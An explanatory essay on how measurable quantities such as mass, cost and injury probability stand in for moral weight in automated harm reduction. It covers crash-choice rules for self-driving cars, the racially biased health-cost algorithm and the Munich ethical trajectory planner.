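# Size, counts and severity scores as stand-ins for moral weight in automated harm reduction

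## How a measurable quantity comes to stand for moral weight

Many automated systems exist to reduce harm. A self-driving car looks for the path with the least dangerous collision risk, a hospital program ranks patients for scarce treatment, and a content filter decides which posts to take down first. Each has to compare harms to different beings, which requires some figure for moral weight, meaning how much a harm to a given being should count in a decision. Designers cannot measure moral weight directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Examples include an object's mass, a number of crashes, and a severity score, which ranks harms or patients by seriousness.

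In the broad sense of the word "proxy", all measurement involves proxies, because no measurement is identical to what it measures. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) uses the word more narrowly, for cases where the stand-in is a different kind of property from the thing wanted, as when the cost of care stands in for the severity of an illness. Mass is a proxy for moral weight in this narrow sense, because the two are different kinds of property however carefully mass is measured.

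### The expected-harm sum

The arithmetic comes from risk analysis, where "risk" means the chance of a bad event multiplied by the size of the loss, rather than just the event or its chance, as in ordinary speech. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, an expected loss of one life. Safety standards also combine chance and size of loss, according to *Risk in Stochastic and Robust Model Predictive Path-Following Control* (2023). *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) does the same, defining risk as expected collision severity.

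With moral weight written in, the sum for one possible action is

expected harm = Σ (pᵢ × sᵢ × wᵢ)

Here i runs over everyone the action might affect, pᵢ is the probability that the action harms them, sᵢ is how severe the harm would be, and wᵢ is their moral weight. If one being could suffer several outcomes, each gets its own term. Severity and weight make up the harm function, a formula that turns facts about a possible event into a number for how bad it would be. The system calculates the sum for every available action and either chooses the action with the lowest sum or rules out any action whose sum exceeds a threshold.

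Goodall discusses a 2015 Google patent that contains a sum of this type. In its example, a self-driving car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would improve the view but add some small dangers. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, while losing the information from a camera in its current position has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, so each has a penalty of 1. If the car plans to turn right at the light, the lane change adds 50 for getting in the way of the turn, which is more than all the crash penalties combined. Goodall notes that the magnitudes are only examples and may not match any working system, but they show that somebody has to choose such numbers.

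The weight w is easy to leave out, but a sum without it either treats every weight as 1 or uses the severity figure to represent both severity and weight. *RACP* (2024) describes a planner for automated driving that computes severity from the masses and speeds of the two parties and the angle at which they collide. The paper states that this measure does not account for ethical considerations such as the vulnerability of road users.

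An invented example shows how much a decision can depend on w. A car must choose between two paths. Path A carries a 10% chance of hitting an empty van, and path B a 2% chance of hitting a child. For simplicity, severity is 1 in both cases.

| | Chance of collision | Weight by size | Expected harm | Weight by what is at stake | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A (empty van) | 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
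| Path B (child) | 2% | 1 | 0.02 | 100 | 2 |

The car takes path B because weighting by size makes it look fifty times better than path A. Weighting by what is at stake makes B 400 times worse, so the car should take A. Both runs use the same sensors, probabilities and arithmetic.

The choice of path depends only on the ratio of the child's assigned weight to the van's. The car is five times as likely to hit the van on path A as the child on path B, so it chooses path A whenever that ratio is above 5. A ratio of 6 leads to the same choice as a ratio of 2,000, so a designer who doesn't know what weight to give a child can use a rough guess, as long as it falls on the right side of 5. If the weights are based on size, the ratio is one tenth, and the car chooses path B.

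### Three points of entry

A proxy can enter at detection, at weighing, or in the records that people keep afterwards.

An automated system has to detect a being before it can count harm to it. A perception system turns sensor readings into a list of objects, and what gets onto the list depends on measurable things like an object's size or the software's confidence that something is there. Suppose the car in the example uses the right weights but fails to detect the child. Path B then has no term for her, so its expected harm is 0, against 0.005 for path A, and the car takes B. Raising the child's weight from 100 to a million would change nothing, because a being that the detector misses has a weight of zero in practice. If the car is only partly confident that someone is there, the term is smaller but still counts. Goodall describes a car that is 90% confident there is a pedestrian on the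 sidewalk and estimates a 70% chance that she will run out, which makes a 63% chance that somebody enters the road.

Anyone who has to weigh one harm against another is likely to look for a measurable proxy. Designers of driving software may use mass and speed, and a hospital short of ventilators may rank patients by an organ failure score. These quantities measure something relevant. A fast, heavy collision is worse, other things being equal, so the proxy tends to work in the cases its designers had in mind.

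The last stage is recording what happened, in a police report, an insurance claim, a hospital bill or a rating on an injury scale. Engineers use these records to judge whether the system works and to train its successor. If a car kills an animal and nobody reports it, the records show a trip without harm. Errors in the records can therefore lead the next system to weigh harms wrongly.

### Why designers accept crude proxies

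Measurable quantities stand in for moral weight partly because of what data are available. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behavior, which courts and police see only in part, from targets that could be measured if not for practical barriers, such as every patient's detailed health needs. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) adds that organizations often reuse data collected for another purpose, and that the gap between proxy and goal can differ between groups of people. A better study could often measure severity, but it could not measure moral weight, so more collision data would not settle how a dog compares with a cyclist.

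Speed matters too. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which describes a planner from Munich, calls for a harm estimate that the car can calculate quickly while driving.

Goodall's argument for explicit sums rests on transparency. After a crash, investigators can ask for the car's calculation and trace why it acted as it did, which they could hardly do with a black-box system. Engineers can then adjust a probability or a magnitude. A sum also always yields an action, whereas fixed rules can conflict or make a car do something reckless. Goodall considers a proposed set of rules that puts avoiding pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. A car following them might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle when it could have braked and accepted a mild, low-speed collision. This is a good objection to rigid rules,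 but the transparency argument is weaker than it looks, because an investigator who finds the number that tipped the decision still has to ask why anyone chose it.

Many designers also do not want machines to rank people, which is a moral reason to leave information out. Goodall asks what a car should do if it must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet. A car that minimizes harm would always hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and many people would find that unfair. Goodall takes this to suggest that some facts should stay out of the decision, or that minimizing harm is too simple a goal.

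The helmet example supports leaving out particular facts about people. It is much weaker support for the idea that a formula in kilograms is neutral. A car that ranks what it might hit by mass places a child below a van, even if nobody intended that. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for the general problem, in which a model built on the available labels only partly reflects what people care about.

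### Three ways to check a proxy

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. If a regulator pays hospitals according to how many illnesses they record, hospitals will record more illnesses, and the regulator will learn less from the count about who is sick. Something similar can happen even when no one is gaming the measure. A planner that compares thousands of paths and keeps the one with the lowest score will tend to find the odd cases in which a dangerous path scores low.

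Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A system can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated within a group. It can also be well calibrated for one quantity but not another, so "well calibrated" means little unless we know what was being predicted.

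The miss rate is the share of real cases that a detector or classifier fails to find. An overall miss rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. If a detector misses 19 of 1,900 adults and 20 of 100 children, its overall miss rate is just under 2%, but its miss rate for children is 20%.

### Health spending as a proxy for health need

The best-documented failure of a proxy comes from American health care. Health systems run "care management" programs, which give patients with complex needs more attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who need the programs most. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from a large academic hospital.

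The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of their care in the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. For the others above the 55th, their own doctors decided. The score was well calibrated to cost for both Black and White patients. In the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the score was a poor guide to health, since Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

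The gap arose because spending depends on getting care as well as on needing it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues attributed this to barriers such as transport and work, discrimination, and lower trust in the health system. An accurate forecast of spending would therefore understate Black patients' needs. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) argues more generally that comparing an algorithm's performance across groups does not directly show whether it predicts what its designers intended.

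Obermeyer and colleagues measured the proxy's effect in two ways. First, they simulated a ranking with no health gap at the cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Second, they tested a change of target by training new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by the cost model.

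Doctors' judgment corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection at the same scores.

There were reasons for choosing cost. Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that no dataset has a variable named "future health needs", and that sick people do generate costs. The program also aimed partly to save money, and the industry judged such tools by how well they predicted spending. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Obermeyer said that rerunning an algorithm with another variable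 is easy and that the hard part is deciding which variable to use.

New York's regulators immediately wrote to UnitedHealth Group, on October 25, 2019, telling it to show that its product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate by race or to stop using it, Government Technology reported. Yet Obermeyer testified that many of the biased algorithms were still in use in February 2024.

Later that year the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (Code of Federal Regulations), part of a wider rule. It forbids discrimination through such tools and requires reasonable efforts to identify those with inputs that measure race, sex, age and certain other traits. The cost algorithm used age and sex but not race, so the duty to identify would cover it only because of its age and sex inputs. In October 2025 a court struck down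 the gender-identity parts of the wider rule but left the rest in force (Federal Register, 2026). In July 2026 HHS ended liability for unintended racial disparities under its regulations for a separate law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

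## Steering toward the smaller object

Cost could stand in for health because sick people tend to have higher medical bills. Size can similarly stand in for damage in driving, because hitting something big usually damages a car more than hitting something small. The simplest crash rule based on size is that a car that cannot avoid a collision should hit the smallest object within reach. This rule is appealing because a car can estimate an object's size from its sensors without identifying it.

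Philosophers took up crash choices of this kind around 2014, according to Nyholm's (2018) review, *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*. In May 2014, Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, presented one in Wired. In the article's opening, reposted by Payne (2014) in *Autonomous vehicles*, Lin describes a car that must swerve left into a Volvo SUV or right into a Mini Cooper, and asks which way a programmer should send it to minimize harm to others.

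Lin's chapter *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016) gives two answers for a car that must hit either a Mini or an SUV. A car that puts its own occupants first should hit the lightest object available, which is the Mini, while one that puts other people first should hit the SUV. A self-protecting car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother likewise has a reason to hit the girl, because she is lighter.

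### How a collision divides the harm

Injury depends heavily on Δv (delta-v), the change in velocity that a crash imposes on a road user. Suppose vehicles A and B collide in a straight line and stay together afterwards. Their total momentum, mass times velocity, is the same before and after:

m_A v_A + m_B v_B = (m_A + m_B) v

Here v is the velocity they share after the crash. The change for A is the difference between v and v_A, and its size works out as

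Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × closing speed

where the closing speed is how fast the two were approaching each other. For B, m_A goes on top instead. Each vehicle's Δv therefore depends on the other's share of the total mass, and the two always add up to the closing speed.

Suppose a 2,000 kg car is traveling at 15 m/s, about 34 miles per hour. If it hits a stationary 1,000 kg car and both end up moving at 10 m/s, its own occupants undergo a change in velocity of 5 m/s and the people in the other car undergo 10 m/s. If it hits a stationary 3,000 kg vehicle instead, both end up moving at 6 m/s, so the change is 9 m/s for its own occupants and 6 m/s for the others. Hitting the smaller car therefore reduces the change for the car's own occupants by 4 m/s, but the people it hits undergo 4 m/s more than the people in the heavier vehicle would have.

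The crash with the light car uses up 75 kilojoules in crushed metal and heat, compared with 135 for the crash with the heavy vehicle, so someone might defend the rule on the ground that it reduces total damage. But the risk of death seems to rise faster than Δv. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, quotes an analysis of US fatal crashes by Leonard Evans. When two identical vehicles collide, a driver traveling alone is 14% more likely to die than a driver with a passenger, because the passenger's mass makes the vehicle heavier. A passenger adds only about 5% to the mass of an ordinary car.

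Those figures would roughly fit a risk that grows with the cube of Δv. On that assumption, with one person in each vehicle, hitting the light car scores 5³ + 10³ = 1,125 and hitting the heavy one scores 9³ + 6³ = 945. Hitting the light car is then about a fifth worse overall, even though the passenger's own share falls from 729 to 125. This sketch ignores seat belts and how well each vehicle absorbs a crash, and designers instead use injury curves fitted to crash data.

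### Boxes, strollers and cyclists

The rule does worse when the small object is not a vehicle. The table uses the same car and speed, with rough guesses for the masses. A real cyclist would probably not stay against the bumper, so the figures are approximate.

| Stationary object | Mass | Δv for the car | Δv for the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cardboard box | 2 kg | under 0.1 m/s | 15.0 m/s |
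| Stroller with a baby | 20 kg | 0.1 m/s | 14.9 m/s |
| Loaded shopping cart | 50 kg | 0.4 m/s | 14.6 m/s |
| Cyclist with bicycle | 90 kg | 0.6 m/s | 14.4 m/s |

The car's passengers would hardly notice a change of speed in any of these collisions, but the object's speed would change by nearly 15 m/s each time. That change is trivial for a box but can kill a cyclist, a difference that can't be determined from their masses.

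In Stanford CIS's *Google's automated cars may very well save groceries over babies*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worried that a car might be able to handle a shopping cart or a stroller but not both at once. He imagined the headline "Robot car kills baby to save groceries". A loaded cart usually outweighs a stroller, so a car that steers toward the lighter object would hit the stroller. Comparing size instead of mass doesn't help much, because the car would still hit a stroller to avoid an empty refrigerator carton, which is bigger. Reversing the rule also fails, because the car would then drive into a parked truck to avoid an empty box.

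Large objects also differ in ways that their size doesn't show. In one of Goodall's examples, a bus drifts into an automated car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can veer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, causing a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which would probably end in a severe crash but might avoid one if the bus corrects its course. Goodall would compare the paths by their total expected harm, without a separate term for moral weight. Goodall considers the probabilities the harder technical problem but thinks severity raises harder moral questions, such as whether it matters if the bus is empty or if its passengers are children.

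Lin's own bus case shows how much that can matter. A school bus with 28 children appears around a bend on a cliff road, partly in the lane of a car with one occupant. The car can hit the bus or drive off the cliff, which would certainly kill its occupant. Hitting the bus puts 30 people at risk, counting both drivers, so the expected toll is more than one death if each person's chance of dying is above one in 30. At one in three, the expected toll is 10. Without the children, who might add a tenth to the mass of the bus, the same odds would give an expected toll of two-thirds of a death, and staying on the road would be better.

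Other proposals from these years sorted objects by kind. Goodall suggested that developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists agree on a few open rules: property damage is preferable to injury, injury is preferable to death, and vulnerable road users, meaning people without a vehicle body around them, come first. This nearly reverses the smaller-object rule. Google's published numbers were consistent with this ordering. Its patent gives example values of 5,000 for a large truck and 20,000 for a head-on crash, alongside the 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian, according to a report by road.cc. In March 2016 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said that its cars would try hardest to avoid cyclists and pedestrians, and after them other moving things, according to Ethics Alarms' *Self-Driving Car Ethics* (2017).

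Ranking objects by kind is a clear improvement, but it requires the car to identify them correctly. If the software mistakes a stroller for a shopping cart, it gives the baby inside the same priority as a cart.

### Penalizing people who buy protection

A designer who rejects self-protection could program the car to hit the vehicle whose occupants are best protected. Lin imagines cars that exchange data or recognize each other's models, and so hit a Volvo SUV rather than a Ford Pinto, which has a reputation for exploding on impact. There is a decent case for this, because injuries to others would be less severe, which could also mean fewer lawsuits, and because the owner of the automated car brought the new risk onto the road.

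Lin objects that such a program resembles a targeting algorithm. It systematically directs crashes at people who have done nothing wrong, and who may have bought a big, safe car because they have a large family. The helmeted motorcyclist is in the same position. Lin also worries about incentives, since some riders might stop wearing helmets and some buyers might avoid brands known for safety. Goodall also raises the fairness objection, and notes that measuring harm in dollars, with insurance estimates, would lead the car to hit the cheaper of two vehicles.

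The incentive argument looks weak. A helmet helps in every crash, while a forced choice between two riders must be extremely rare, so a rider who left the helmet at home to avoid being chosen would be at greater risk overall. The fairness argument doesn't depend on how often such choices arise, but it can be made against either option. The World Economic Forum's *How self-driving cars can crash ethically* reports a case in which a couch falls off a truck and the car must swerve into an SUV or a sedan. Lin commented that "either way leads to problems". Choosing the sedan burdens people who have less protection, while choosing the SUV burdens people who paid for more. Lin mainly wants manufacturers to debate such choices openly and explain them in advance.

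Manufacturers have reasons to avoid that conversation. Nyholm describes surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues in which people wanted other people's cars to minimize total harm but preferred to ride in cars that would save them. When Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said in 2016 that its cars would always put their occupants first, an outcry forced him to retract the statement. According to Ethics Alarms, Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, then said that it was not for engineers or software to put a value on people's lives, and that it was concentrating on avoiding dilemmas altogether.

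### The reply that dilemmas almost never happen

Many engineers agree with Daimler's last point, according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016). In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The Daily Herald reported that Urmson called it "a fun problem for philosophers" and said that human drivers simply react. *Yikes*, a blog post about Barack Obama's interest in the subject, argues that these cases do not deserve regulators' attention and that the fascination with them might make the world more dangerous.

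The thought experiments do have defects. Nyholm points out that they treat outcomes as certain, leave out most of what matters on a real road and set aside who is responsible. They can also assume that someone is at fault. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) discusses an example in which a cyclist runs a red light, and points out that nearly a dozen US states allow cyclists to do so if they first slow down and check that it is safe.

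The reply is persuasive as advice on where to direct engineering effort. A car that detects hazards from farther away and slows earlier will prevent far more deaths than one with a refined method for choosing whom to hit. Goodall's own fallback for cases the rules don't settle is to "brake and evade".

But braking is not always enough. Lin mentions wet roads and tailgaters, and in the couch case a big rig is close behind. Goodall describes an automated car stopped at a traffic light, surrounded by vehicles, while a distracted truck driver approaches from the rear. Even a car with perfect sensors and instant reactions could not avoid that collision. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* argues that a car designed only to avoid crashes has no way to choose when every path is likely to cause casualties.

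Even ordinary braking divides risk between people. Waymo (2016), the company that grew out of Google's project, described a test driver who braked hard for a pedestrian with another car close behind. Waymo judged the driver entirely right, but added that its software could have accounted for the speeds and trajectories of both cars and the pedestrian, and perhaps created some extra margin. Braking more gently gives the driver behind more time to react but brings the car closer to the pedestrian.

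A car can also move harm onto others without aiming at anyone. In another of Lin's cases, an automated car has stopped for children crossing the road when a pickup truck comes up fast from behind. The car follows a sensible rule, to avoid a collision if it safely can, and turns right, out of the truck's path. Its passenger avoids a minor injury, but the truck hits the children.

The rarity argument is weakest for routine choices, such as where a car sits in its lane. *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013), a Google patent, describes software that estimates when the car will be alongside each nearby object and assigns a sideways gap based on the object's size, speed and type. The software then weights the gaps to find a path, treating some as strict and others as flexible. Large trucks, fast cars, motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians all get a wider gap than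 slow cars, so larger objects don't always get more room. Still, a car with a truck on its left and a small car on its right would tend to move toward the small car.

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and sideswipes one small car and one truck per million miles. A new lane position changes the rates to 1.2 small cars and 0.8 trucks. The total stays at 200 crashes a year, but 20 of them have shifted from trucks to small cars, even though no vehicle ever had to choose between hitting a car and hitting a truck. Following distance can have a similar effect. If the software leaves longer gaps behind heavy vehicles to protect the fleet's passengers, a larger share of the remaining rear-end crashes will involve light vehicles, whose occupants undergo the larger Δv.

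Speed is a choice of this kind too. Goodall, quoted by Ethics Alarms, said that a car that guaranteed a pedestrian's safety would have to slow to a crawl whenever someone was walking nearby. Any faster speed trades a little of the pedestrian's safety for the passengers' time. Engineers made such trades long before cars drove themselves. In an essay for Stanford CIS (2012), Bryant Walker Smith writes that antilock brakes without electronic stability control lower the risk of a fatal collision for people outside the car but may raise it for those inside.

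## A driving planner that scores harm by mass and speed

Lane position and speed divide risk between people on every trip, so a planner that handles them openly has to estimate harm constantly, even when no crash is expected. A group at the Technical University of Munich has built such a planner, which Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp presented in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, a journal article published in February 2023. Geisslinger's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives a fuller account.

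Geisslinger starts with a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the risk to the cyclist, and moving left increases the risk to the car's own occupants. The planner has to quantify both risks.

### From a path to a risk

Ten times a second, the planner generates candidate paths for the next two seconds, which vary in the car's final sideways position and speed. A neural network uses a map and up to two seconds of each road user's past movement to predict where that road user will be. The prediction for each moment is a probability distribution over positions, and the collision probability p is roughly the share of that distribution that overlaps the car's outline. The distributions ignore the edge of the road, so they place some of the probability where nobody could drive. Geisslinger acknowledges that the planner therefore underestimates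 the chance of a collision.

The planner multiplies p by an estimate of harm, H, to get a risk for each road user at each moment. It uses each road user's highest risk to represent the whole path, because the risks at successive moments aren't independent and can't simply be added up.

Next, it discards paths that the car could not physically drive, that run into something, or that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. From the rest it picks the path with the lowest total penalty, which combines risk with considerations such as lost time. If every path exceeds the maximum risk, the planner ignores time and comfort and takes the path with the lowest risk penalty.

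The threshold can produce cautious driving without a specific rule for it. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, the car is behind a slow scooter on a rural road, with trucks coming the other way. The car overtakes when there is no threshold, because staying behind the scooter would take too long, but stays behind when the threshold is one in ten million. This only works if the planner looks far enough ahead, and a one-second horizon is too short to reveal the danger of overtaking.

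### The harm function

To estimate H, the planner first calculates Δv for each party, using the formula from the previous section extended to collisions at an angle α:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

The square root is the closing speed. The planner then converts Δv into harm:

H = P(MAIS3+) = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

MAIS3+ comes from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which rates each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (beyond treatment). A person's MAIS is the highest rating among their injuries, and MAIS3+ means at least one injury rated 3 (serious) or higher. H is the estimated probability that a collision causes such an injury. The coefficient c₁ sets how steeply that probability rises with Δv, c₀ sets how large Δv must be before it rises much, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that is hit.

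The Munich group fitted the coefficients to crash records from the US federal Crash Report Sampling System, with one set for protected road users, such as people in cars and trucks, and another for unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The curve for unprotected users gives a higher harm value at the same Δv.

The table applies the function to a 2,000 kg car that hits something stationary at 15 m/s, as in the previous section. It uses invented coefficients, with c₁ = 0.3, c_area = 0, and c₀ = 5 for protected road users and 3 for unprotected ones.

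| Stationary object | Δv for the car | H for the car | Δv for the other party | H for the other party | Total H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car (1,000 kg) | 5.0 m/s | 0.03 | 10.0 m/s | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Heavy vehicle (3,000 kg) | 9.0 m/s | 0.09 | 6.0 m/s | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Cyclist (90 kg) | 0.6 m/s | 0.01 | 14.4 m/s | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Hitting the cyclist is now by far the worst option, even though the cyclist is the lightest of the three. The planner calculates harm for both parties, so it counts the large change in the cyclist's speed. It then uses the unprotected curve, which turns that change into an H of 0.79, where the protected curve would give 0.33. An empty cardboard box adds nothing to H, which covers only injuries to people. This scoring is a large improvement on steering toward the smaller object, mostly because it accounts for who undergoes the Δv and whether they are inside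 a vehicle.

H is an odd measure of harm because it gives only the probability of an injury at or above one threshold, MAIS3+. A broken thigh bone and a fatal head injury both meet that threshold. This was partly a choice, since *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* declines to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Geisslinger assumes that the probability of a serious injury rises and falls with the severity of the crash. That's reasonable at moderate speeds, but the curve flattens as the probability approaches 1. With the invented coefficients, a pedestrian's H rises only from 0.82 at a Δv of 15 m/s to 0.99 at 25 m/s, although death becomes far more likely over that range.

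The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has published its own injury curves based on a different set of crash records. It warns that these records overrepresent severe crashes and often lack a value for Δv. They also have no injury ratings for people in vehicles more than ten years old, so the curves may not apply to people in older cars.

The planner evaluates H for a vast number of possible collisions, so calculation time limits how detailed the harm function can be. On a laptop, the unoptimized prototype needed about 1.1 milliseconds to plan each path without risk assessment, and another 1.6 milliseconds for risk and responsibility. The harm function took about a quarter of the added time. Weighing one person's risk against another's took about a thousandth, so almost all the added time goes to estimating the risks.

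### Sharing out the risk

Once every road user has a risk on every path, the planner compares the paths by combining four costs, each based on its own principle.

The Bayes cost is the average of everyone's risk. A planner that used it alone would minimize total risk, as in the expected-harm sum with every moral weight set to 1. The equality cost is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. The maximin cost is the greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ that makes it comparable to the other costs. Geisslinger traces the maximin principle to the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off.

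Geisslinger uses a choice between two options to show why the Bayes cost might not be enough. In option A, one person has a 50% risk of harm 1.0 and the other has no risk. In option B, both people have a 50% risk of harm 0.6. With γ set to 1, the costs are:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Equality | 0.50 | 0 |
| Maximin | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The Bayes cost favors A, while the other two favor B, which Geisslinger suspects many people would choose.

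The other principles also give bad results when used alone. A planner using only equality would choose certain harm of 1.0 for two people over a 10% risk of harm 0.1 for one of them, because the first option treats both alike. A planner using only maximin would choose certain harm of 0.6 for one person and 0.5 for another over a 50% risk of harm 1.0 for each. Since H is a probability of serious injury, the maximin planner has chosen injury risks of 60% and 50% over 50% and 50%, which is worse for one person and no better for the other. The choice makes sense only if a crash with an H of 1.0 also causes worse injuries than one with an H of 0.6. That is likely on real roads, but H doesn't measure how much worse the injuries are.

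The responsibility cost works as a discount. The full formula is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) Σ rᵢRᵢ

where J_B, J_E and J_M are the Bayes, equality and maximin costs, w_B, w_E and w_M are their weights, n is the number of road users, Rᵢ is the risk to road user i, and rᵢ is that road user's share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1. In the Bayes part of the sum, each person's risk therefore counts 1 − rᵢ times as much as it otherwise would. This is a moral weight in the full sense, and it is the only one in the planner that differs from person to person.

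Drivers of motor vehicles get a small rᵢ because their vehicles bring danger to the road, and people who break traffic rules get a larger one. Keeping rᵢ below 1 ensures the car never gains by endangering someone. Part of the rationale is that pedestrians might otherwise step in front of automated cars, knowing the cars will stop.

Discounting harm to people who break rules could disproportionately affect children. A child who chases a ball into the road has broken a rule, and the planner has no information about her age that would let it exempt her from the discount. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* concedes a similar point about a pedestrian who runs into the street to escape an attacker. Geisslinger leaves the values of rᵢ to later research.

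To set the other three weights, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine choices like the one between options A and B. The 247 usable responses gave average weights of 53.5% for Bayes, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. With these weights, option B scores 0.37 and option A scores 0.54, where lower is better. Some combination of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers, so the principles seem to capture much of how people think about such choices. But about 80% of participants were men, and most were German and in their twenties. Geisslinger also notes that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus.

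### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some come from recordings of real traffic, and others were made by hand to be difficult. The other road users follow fixed paths and never react to the car, so the tests leave out the responsibility cost.

The table gives the total harm from all simulated collisions, roughly the expected number of serious injuries. The baseline planner ignores risk, the selfish planner counts only risk to its own car, and the ethical planner uses the survey weights. Vulnerable road users are also part of the "other road users" column.

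| Planner | Own car | Other road users | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the benefit comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner cut harm to other road users by 60% compared with the baseline, since avoiding a collision to protect the car usually protects the other party too.

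The ethical planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the selfish one, but total harm fell by only 2%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the automated car, whose harm rose by 0.51. But subtracting vulnerable road users from all other road users implies that harm to people in other vehicles rose by more, from 3.16 with the selfish planner to 4.23 with the ethical one, an increase of 1.07.

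The Bayes cost alone did slightly better than the ethical mixture for everyone except vulnerable road users, for whom it did nearly as well. Such small differences may not mean much. The earlier article weighted the principles equally and found that the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to other road users, and attributed this partly to the small number of accidents.

Adding a risk threshold changed total harm more than the choice between selfish, ethical and Bayes planning did. When Geisslinger added a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 to the ethical planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter threshold of one in a million gave 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the higher figure to slowing down or stopping, which can cause collisions when the surrounding traffic never reacts.

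The planners' paths usually differ so little that a person watching a single scenario would hardly notice which one was driving. The differences in harm appear only over many trips, as with the shift in lane position that moved 20 crashes a year from trucks to small cars.

A more basic limitation of the scoring is that the tests measure harm with the same function that the planner minimizes. If H is inaccurate for some group of people, the planner will treat them badly and the results will still look good. Researchers can at least look for such errors, because the code is public in TUMFTM's online repository *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. Rerunning all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics card.

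### What the function leaves out

The first fit to the crash records rated a crash into the driver's side of a car as worse than the same crash into the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often and so more people get hurt there. A planner with those coefficients would favor hitting other cars on the passenger's side. Geisslinger corrected this by making the impact areas symmetrical, so that the model assigns equal harm to both sides.

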